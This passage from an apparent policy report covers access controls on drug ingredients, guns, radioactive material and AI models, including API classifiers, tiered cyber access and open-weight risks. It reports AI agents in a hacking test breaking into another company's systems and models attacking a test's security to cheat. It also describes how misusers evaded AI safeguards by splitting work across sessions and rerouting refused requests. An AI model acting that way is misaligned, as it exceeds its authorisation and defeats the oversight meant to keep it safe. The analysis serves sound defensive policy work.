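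Later controls on shoppers had much less effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy, and most of them required customers to show identification. Methamphetamine producers had turned to these medicines because earlier laws had cut off other sources. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compared states using the laws' different starting dates and estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so they estimated that domestic production fell by only about 25 percent. They found no rise in price and no change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals.

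Imports from Mexico probably explain why use didn't fall. According to a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr that Giommoni and colleagues summarise, the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. In the areas nearest the Mexican border, the imported share of the market then rose from about 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent. The switch to imports prevented 62 to 83 percent of the price increase that would otherwise have happened.

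This measures displacement directly. The laws still did some good, since home laboratories produce toxic waste and having fewer of them is a benefit. But GAO found that laboratory incidents fell after the sales limits and then rose again as producers changed how they obtained the medicine and made the drug.

Amphetamine-related hospital stays nationwide followed a similar pattern, falling from 83,873 in 2005 to 55,447 in 2008 before rising to 206,180 in 2015, according to *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs*. Mexico was also tightening its controls during the fall, so American sales limits can't account for all of it. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, conclude that precursor control was probably worth its cost at first but that producers' long-run adjustments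 weakened it. The burden on lawful customers remains, since they still have to show identification to buy cold medicine.

### Which precursor controls worked

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin, and judged 14 of the measures effective. These were both closures of companies that supplied drug producers, five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, and only seven of the 25 controls on shops. Large producers don't buy their ingredients from pharmacies, so limits on what shoppers can buy hardly affect them.

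The count is a rough guide because it includes the 1995 rule and the 1995 closure as separate successes, and because most of the studies are American. None of the studies looked closely at enforcement, so nobody knows whether the controls that failed were badly designed or badly enforced.

The effects of controls on cocaine and heroin ingredients seem to have lasted longer. Heroin prices rose by 93 percent after the 1989 federal law, and the disruption continued for two to five years. After a 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, the number of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 32 percent and recovered little in the following years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers can't move their operations as easily and have fewer substitute chemicals.

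*It's hard to change a market*, by Shostack, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who credited the success of 1995 to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients and thought it would be hard to repeat with cocaine and heroin. The later results may have proved them wrong, but they come from only a few studies, mostly by the same researchers. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to check whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries that get it from South America. It should have if the American rule disrupted production there.

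### Background checks on gun buyers

When the Brady Act took effect in 1994, 18 states already had similar background checks and 32 had to introduce new procedures. Ludwig and Cook (2000) compared the two groups and found that homicide rates followed much the same course in both. The one clear difference was that the gun suicide rate among people aged 55 and over fell by about 0.9 per 100,000 more in the states with new procedures. The fall was larger where the act had introduced a waiting period as well as a check, so the delay may have mattered more than the check.

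This result doesn't prove that the checks had no effect on homicide. If the checks made it harder to buy guns in one state and smuggle them into another, homicide may have fallen in the comparison states too. Refused buyers could still turn to private sellers.

Several states have closed that gap by requiring checks on private sales as well, but studies of individual states have mostly found no effect. Requiring a permit seems to do more:

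| State and change | Estimated effect on gun homicides |
|---|---|
| California extended checks to private sales, 1991 | No significant change |
| Indiana and Tennessee repealed such checks, 1998 | No significant change |
| Connecticut introduced permits, 1995 | −40%, later re-estimated at −28% |
| Missouri repealed permits, 2007 | +23%, later re-estimated at +47% |

The first Missouri figure comes from a 2014 study by Webster and colleagues, and the others come from Degli Esposti and colleagues. California began barring people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns in the same year as its other measure, so the study there assessed the two together, and it found no effect.

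One likely reason for the weak results is that many sales still take place without a check. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 22 percent of gun owners had acquired their latest gun without one, even in states that required it. When Colorado and Washington extended checks to private sales, the number of checks didn't detectably rise. Many county law enforcement officials in Colorado had said they wouldn't enforce the law.

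Permits may work better because officials have more time to examine each buyer, and because having to apply may deter someone acting on impulse or buying for a friend. It is also easier for a private seller to ask for a permit than to arrange a background check. These explanations are plausible, but researchers haven't established which ones matter.

### How far to trust the gun studies

The permit estimates come from only two states, and both also changed other gun laws. Connecticut passed a law in 1999 that let police seize guns from dangerous people, and Missouri lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun after it repealed its permit requirement. Those changes may account for some of the estimated effect. Earlier and later estimates also differ widely, which shows how much the results depend on the years and method that researchers choose.

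*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, a 2024 study of more states, also linked permit requirements to lower gun homicide. But it could not rule out that states are more likely to adopt these requirements when gun homicide is already low or falling. States also often change several gun laws at once. Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that isolating the effect of one law is so difficult that researchers often estimate the laws' joint effect instead.

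The studies that found no effect have problems too. Charbonneau and colleagues studied non-fatal gun crime in five states that had extended background checks to private sales, hoping that a more common crime would give a clearer answer. They estimated that gun robberies rose by 0.5 per 100,000 people, but their margin of error ranged from a fall of 9.7 to a rise of 8.4. The average rate was roughly 30 per 100,000, so the checks could have prevented almost a third of gun robberies without the study detecting it.

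The research organisation RAND has reviewed studies of gun laws for a decade. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies. It said it was more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, RAND found moderate evidence that background checks by gun dealers reduce gun homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides, but only limited evidence for permit laws.

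These findings can be consistent with the table above because RAND rates the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Permits could have a large effect and still get a low rating because few states have changed their permit laws. RAND's more favourable view of checks on private sales is harder to reconcile with the single-state studies. Some studies that compare many states over time link these checks to lower homicide, but others don't.

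### Attempts to buy radioactive material

Covert tests avoid some of these problems because the investigators know that the buyer is a fraud and can see whether anyone notices. GAO has tested American controls on radioactive material three times. Such material could be used in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states, and state regulators license them in the rest.

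GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes a test in which investigators got a federal licence for a company that existed only on paper, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. The investigators also applied to a state regulator but withdrew when officials said they would visit the company. The NRC suspended licensing and then began requiring a visit or a face-to-face meeting with most new applicants.

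That change seems to have helped. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that regulators refused a licence to two of three fictitious companies set up by GAO investigators, after officials visited the premises and asked searching questions. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances, and they received a licence. Suppliers again agreed to sell to them.

In the latest test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators placed orders directly with suppliers. Two orders succeeded, though GAO refused the deliveries. A third failed because someone spotted the fraud, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO recommended stricter checks at the point of sale, and the NRC drafted a rule, but its commissioners split two to two on whether to propose it. By March 2026, the NRC had carried out neither of GAO's 2022 recommendations.

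Three attempts at a time are too few to calculate a success rate, but they suggest that a check works better when an official meets and questions the applicant. This fits the gun studies' more favourable results for permits. The attempts also show that fixing one check isn't enough if a buyer can succeed at another stage. But as with the disguised orders to DNA suppliers, a successful purchase doesn't show that an attack would have followed, because a real attacker would risk arrest and still have to build a weapon.

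### Casual and determined misusers

Access controls seem to work best against people who give up easily. A buyer acting on impulse may change their mind during a waiting period, and someone who makes small amounts of methamphetamine at home may stop when cold medicine becomes hard to get. Large drug producers are less likely to stop because they have money, contacts and a reason to keep trying.

The number of people a check stops can therefore overstate how much harm it prevents. The limits on cold medicine closed 36 percent of laboratories but cut production by only 25 percent, because the laboratories that survived tended to be larger. Checks on weapons may have the same limitation if the people who could do the most harm are also the most skilled and patient. The share of misusers stopped, as used in the break-even rule, should be weighted more heavily towards dangerous people than incompetent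 ones.

A check may still be more effective against a determined attacker than against a drug producer. Drug users go on buying, so when one producer runs out of ingredients, others can profit by replacing its supply. Nobody has a similar reason to take the place of a bomber who couldn't get the chemicals. Drug producers also buy repeatedly and can learn from their failures, while a would-be bomber may attract the police's attention on the first attempt.

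A control that halves the drug supply for 18 months prevents a great deal of harm, even if the market then recovers completely. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, and one who is willing to wait 18 months may do just as much damage afterwards. Delaying an attacker helps only if the police find them, they give up, or defences improve in the meantime.

### Applying the results to rare disasters

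The percentages from drug and gun studies can't simply be applied to a bombing or a pandemic. Mass shootings are the closest thing in the gun research to a rare, large harm, and RAND notes that even estimates of how often they happen are inconsistent because definitions differ.

The reasons controls worked or failed are more useful than the percentages. Controls on drug ingredients did best when they cut off something producers needed and couldn't easily replace, and did badly when producers could turn to another chemical or another country. A government considering a check on a new product can investigate those conditions before any disaster happens by counting suppliers, looking for substitutes and sending test buyers.

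The studies also allow a rough estimate of how much displacement could weaken a check. In the earlier example of a hypothetical chemical, a check that stopped 40 percent of undeterred misusers was worthwhile if each misuse would do more than $10 million of harm. If displacement cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the check's benefit, as it did with methamphetamine prices, that threshold would rise to between about $26 million and $59 million. The check would then not be worthwhile for many ordinary crimes, but it would still be worthwhile against an attack that did $1 billion of damage.

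This calculation still assumes that one buyer in a million is malicious. Researchers can't estimate that rate from drug and gun studies for a weapon that hardly anyone has tried to make. If the true rate were one in 100 million, the threshold would be a hundred times higher.

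## Where an AI model can be gated: hosted access and downloadable weights

Access controls on AI, like controls on drug ingredients, depend on whether someone can refuse a would-be misuser and whether the misuser can find a substitute.

The developer of a hosted model has far more control over its customers than a gun dealer has, while one that publishes the weights has less:

| | Gun from a dealer | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
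|---|---|---|---|
| When can the supplier refuse? | At the sale | At every request | Only before publication |
| Can the supplier see how the customer uses it? | No | Usually | No |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | No, though police may seize it | Yes, at any time | No |
| Can the customer copy it? | Only with tools and skill | Not directly, but its answers can help to train an imitation | Yes, without limit |

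In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) calls publishing weights irreversible. Users can pass on copies, switch off any filters around the model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can control access only once, when it decides whether to publish.

### How API gating works

A customer opens an account with an email address and a payment method. The developer may block customers in countries it doesn't serve, and some developers also check identity documents. The customer's software sends requests with a key, a long password that links each request to the account.

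Before the model answers, a classifier scores the request. A classifier is a program trained on examples, in this case to tell harmless text from dangerous text. The system refuses any request that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Some classifiers also check the answer. The model itself may refuse too, because developers train models to turn down certain requests.

Even an accurate classifier blocks many honest users, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would block 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If staff spent one minute reviewing each blocked request, the developer would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days. In practice, the developer has to let the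 classifier decide most cases and investigate only a few.

The server normally logs requests and answers, and software and investigators later search the logs for suspicious patterns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who split their work on weapons software across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A reviewer who sees the whole history is more likely to recognize what the work was for. But some services promise not to keep the content of requests, which leaves reviewers much less to examine.

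If investigators find a violation, the developer can suspend the account, along with any others that seem to belong to the same person. It can also warn other companies and the authorities.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this approach and set out the reasoning for it. At the time, AI researchers were mostly debating what to publish and what to keep secret. Shevlane argued that this debate was too narrow, because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them what they need to rebuild it.

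Withholding part of the information works badly because no partial release allows only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the whole model and get the same offensive answers.

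Structured access combines two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data or screen out customers who plan to use it that way. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these limits by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane compared structured access to screening DNA orders.

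Shevlane's main example in 2022 was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. OpenAI approved each user and each application built on the model. Developers now sell powerful models to the general public and rely much more on automatic checks. The models also do more than write text. According to Anthropic, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report. Cutting off access can therefore stop an attack that is already under way, although it cannot take back instructions that a user has already read.

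Shevlane also suggested that governments might regulate decisions about access, as the US Commerce Department did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Resellers have made it harder for the developer to control who uses a model. They buy access and pass on requests from their own customers, so the developer may see one account that dozens of people use. Checking the account holder then reveals little about who is making the requests.

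### Suspension as punishment after the act

A classifier can block a dangerous answer whether or not the customer fears a penalty. An account suspension comes after the customer has made the requests and, often, received the answers. It is therefore an act-based sanction and deters only people who would mind losing the account.

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help applying for a grant to fund work that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

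Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location. This interrupted the work, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that other companies' models received the requests Claude would refuse.

Deterrence theory explains why this penalty is so weak. Suppose a replacement account costs $50 and the developer catches half of all misusers. The expected penalty is $25, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious attack. An honest company that has built its products on the model could lose far more from a mistaken suspension, so the penalty is heaviest for customers who probably have the least reason to misuse the model.

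Tougher penalties would also be hard to justify in these cases. Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. One used Claude for weeks to plan research on bird flu, but classifiers on the stronger models restricted the researcher to two of the weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited help. Another customer had a much stronger model draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed that request because the research aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

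Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans in that period. Such numbers show that the company acts on what it finds, but not what share of misusers it catches, because nobody can count those it missed.

### Copying a hosted model

Customers who cannot download a hosted model may still be able to copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Many developers legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

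At its peak, that campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A business that had automated part of its work might send as many from one account. The questions can also be harmless, such as ordinary programming tasks, so a classifier for dangerous content would not flag them. To detect such a campaign, the developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts are working together.

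Distillation raises the risk of misuse because the copy lacks the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either subject.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to worry about imitators. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) cites a *Scientific American* writer who says AI companies' most obvious interest here is protecting their lead. The figures come only from Anthropic, but they include evidence that gating can make a difference. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of its safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. The safeguards displaced the copying attempts to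 other models, though the Claude model Zhipu turned to was less capable than Fable.

Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief would have the model itself rather than an imitation. The thief could also give copies to any number of people, whereas a stolen rifle arms only one person at a time. Controlling access to a hosted model therefore depends on securing the servers that hold it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

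For most people who want to misuse AI, the easiest substitute for a hosted model is one whose weights are already public. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how far such models lag behind closed ones in hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed most like a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models.

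The research group Epoch AI has made several estimates of its own, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects:

| Ability | Source | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the lag more accurately.

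A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Some misusers have to wait longer because the best open models need expensive computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card took up to a year to match the most advanced models. Someone who doesn't want to wait can rent a larger open model from a hosting company, but the company can refuse them.

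### What the delay gives defenders

Suppose a new closed model can find software flaws that earlier models missed. The developer gives defenders access, and each month they fix 20 percent of the flaws that remain. If open models catch up after four to seven months, between 41 and 21 percent of the flaws are left. With the earlier lag of six to ten months, between 26 and 11 percent would have been left. Attackers therefore have roughly one and a half to two times as many flaws to exploit under the shorter lag.

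This assumes that defenders can pass the developer's checks. If the developer refuses a hospital's security team as often as it refuses criminals, the delay achieves much less. Defenders also have to start again when the next model finds flaws that this one missed.

A lead of several months doesn't help much once a flaw becomes public. CrowdStrike (2026), a cybersecurity company, reported that a group linked to Belarus became active just over 20 hours after one flaw was disclosed. In an Epoch AI experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster, but gating other models would not have prevented these attacks.

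### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker stole data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to computers the attacker controlled. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000.

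The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free, open-source program from China that uses AI to look for weaknesses in computer systems. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mostly used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Coker adds that the attacker asked Claude for help finding online groups that might buy the stolen data.

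Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. If so, a company handled each request and could have refused it, even though DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models. The attack is better evidence that gating fails when some hosts don't check properly than that nobody can control open models. DNA screening fails in a similar way if one supplier in ten fills a dangerous order. Any refusals from the commercial models did not stop the campaign either.

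Avis argues instead that investigators did not need an identity check to trace the attack, because CrowdStrike found the attacker's chat histories and settings in folders left open on the internet. But CrowdStrike found them only after the attacker had stolen the data, and a more careful criminal would not have left the folders open.

### Whether gating still matters once weights circulate

Critics argue that gating a hosted model is pointless when anyone can download a similar one. They compare it to export controls on encryption, which became pointless when equivalent software was available abroad. In their view, people who want to misuse a model switch to the downloadable one, while honest customers of the hosted model have harmless requests refused.

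How much harm a developer prevents by restricting a closed model depends on whether open models can do the same task. Open models can already write fraudulent emails, so blocking a closed model from writing them prevents very little harm. If only the newest closed models can do something dangerous, restricting them keeps that ability from misusers until open models catch up. Developers should therefore be prepared to drop some restrictions as open models improve, and to add others for new abilities.

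Developers who want to publish weights can use the same reasoning. Zhang defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds to what is already available. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its best closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open models scored about as well, so one more seemed to add little risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, small additions can accumulate until open models are very dangerous, without any single release looking like a large step.

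Open release also has benefits. Zhang mentions that it helps researchers, keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and lets outsiders examine the models for flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

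Downloadable weights also make users less dependent on the provider. In October 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published the weights of Kolibri, a model for public bodies and businesses that don't want their data on American or Chinese servers. A foreign government that saw Fable disappear in June may reasonably prefer a model that nobody else can switch off.

Supporters of gating reply that even a temporary restriction delays misuse and reduces the number of people who can misuse a model. The second claim looks weak for hacking. Running a large open model takes money and some skill, but the Korean attacker seems to have avoided most of that by using a reseller, and programs like ARTEX do much of the technical work.

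The argument is stronger when an attack needs physical materials. An open model might explain how to make a pathogen, but the user still needs the DNA, and a synthesis company can refuse the order. A hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so others have fewer later chances to intervene.

Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The ban could not take away the simulation software the group had already built, which worked without Claude. But the group still needed a working rocket, and its test launch appears to have failed.

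## Tiered access to AI models

The developer of a hosted model can refuse any request, but often can't tell from the wording whether it should. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might both ask for a program that exploits a known flaw, the hospital to test its repair and the gang to break in. Tiered access lets the developer vet both and help only the hospital.

### What changes between tiers

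A higher tier may come with a more capable model. OpenAI reserves several models for vetted cybersecurity organisations. It trained one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and to be better at some kinds of hacking.

A tier can also reduce refusals without making the model more capable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Fable blocked hacking requests that Mythos would carry out.

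Monitoring can vary by tier too. Vetted users often have to let the developer keep records of their requests in return for fewer refusals. Tiers can also be stricter than the default. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts the company considers high-risk get more refusals, along with monitoring designed to catch misuse spread over several conversations.

### The hacking tests behind the tiers

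The access tiers of 2026 followed a rapid rise in AI models' hacking ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

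The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

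OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached 71.4 percent on the expert exercises, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models beat the trend the institute had estimated in February, a doubling of hacking ability every 4.7 months.

The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

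| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore a better guide to the hacking ability that access tiers withhold than to what an ordinary customer could do.

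OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating. The security company Irregular also found a large improvement when it tested the model on real software and hardware, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

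Some sceptics think developers exaggerate the danger. As Epoch AI describes their argument, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet releasing GPT-5.5 to the public caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI released it with safeguards that block many hacking requests, so the lack of a catastrophe could mean that the danger was small or that the safeguards worked.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

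OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in widely used web software. When a customer asks for a program that demonstrates an attack, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool for identifying systems with the flaw. It writes the program for a verified defender, but declines a further request to try the attack on a live system and offers to check the defender's own systems for the flaw. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live system and reports that the tool worked against a local test server.

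The request to attack a live system did not prove that the customer was allowed to attack it. At the highest level of access, OpenAI relies on its prior vetting of the customer, the customer's promise to obey the law, and monitoring.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers above the default, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced hacking requests in an internal test:

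| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests. It is meant for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, which this test did not measure. For someone whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission, the important step is moving from Blue to Red.

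OpenAI has since limited the benefits of Blue on its newest models. By late November, Blue customers got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but had the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's help pages. Only organisations approved for Red could get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, the company had said that Blue customers would later get access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work, but most of them still had the standard safeguards on that model too. OpenAI thus required more vetting as its models became more dangerous, so many approved defenders had to do their most sensitive work with an older model.

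### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, to a small, selected group of organisations that protect important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give them time to repair flaws before similar models reached attackers or the general public. The company has been expanding the project with the US government.

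In August, Anthropic also began offering some of Mythos's results without direct access to the model. A customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it to write an attack. This lets Anthropic serve many more customers with less vetting. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends heavily on whether the customer owns the code.

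Security workers who need direct access can apply to a separate programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that the company introduced in October. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and the tools for them. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to transfer money.

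An individual who applies for Defense Access must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and every applicant describes their security work. Red Team applicants must also show that they are real testers. An established testing company can use a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw as proof. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work.

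The two companies' rules were broadly similar in early December:

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply? | Individuals for Blue, organisations for Blue or Red | Individuals for Defense, organisations for any tier |
| What does the company check? | Identity, planned work, and the applicant's security skills | Identity, planned work and account security, plus proof of testing experience for Red Team |
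| What does approval unlock? | Fewer refusals on models that depend on the tier, and specialised models for Red | Fewer refusals on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, for work that depends on the tier |
| What stays forbidden? | Attacks without permission, resale, and use in products for customers | Extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent |
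| Does the company keep records of requests? | Yes, unless it separately agrees not to | Yes, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Who decides? | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the US government involved in reviews for Specialized Access |

Anthropic also caps the number of people who can use an organisation's access at 75 for Red Team and 25 for Specialized. A company needs further approval to use Claude for security work for clients. These rules make it harder for an approved customer to resell its access.

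Vetting customers doesn't cover every danger, because a model may do something an honest customer never asked for. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested whether its models would cheat by attacking the security systems around a test. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The safety of a tier with weak safeguards therefore also depends on the model staying within the customer's instructions.

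### Vetted access to biology

Approval for hacking work does not give users access to advanced biological capabilities. Researchers can apply for those through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced both programmes with Mythos 5.1.

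Biologists may be easier to vet than security researchers. Many work for institutions with a biosafety officer, and Americans who handle the most dangerous pathogens already need FBI clearance, whereas a skilled security researcher may work alone and have no formal qualifications. But vetting offers little protection against insiders, and one mistaken approval could do far more harm in biology than in most hacking.

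### The government's early access

The companies design their own tiers, but since June the US government has also influenced who gets the most capable models first. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary review.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

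The security argument, which Anthropic also made for Project Glasswing, is that companies that run important systems can repair flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. The order also directed officials to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get AI security tools.

The first major test came before the review was ready. On 26 June, two weeks after the export directive that took Fable and Mythos offline, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes these customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI's announcement said only that the company had told the government about their participation.

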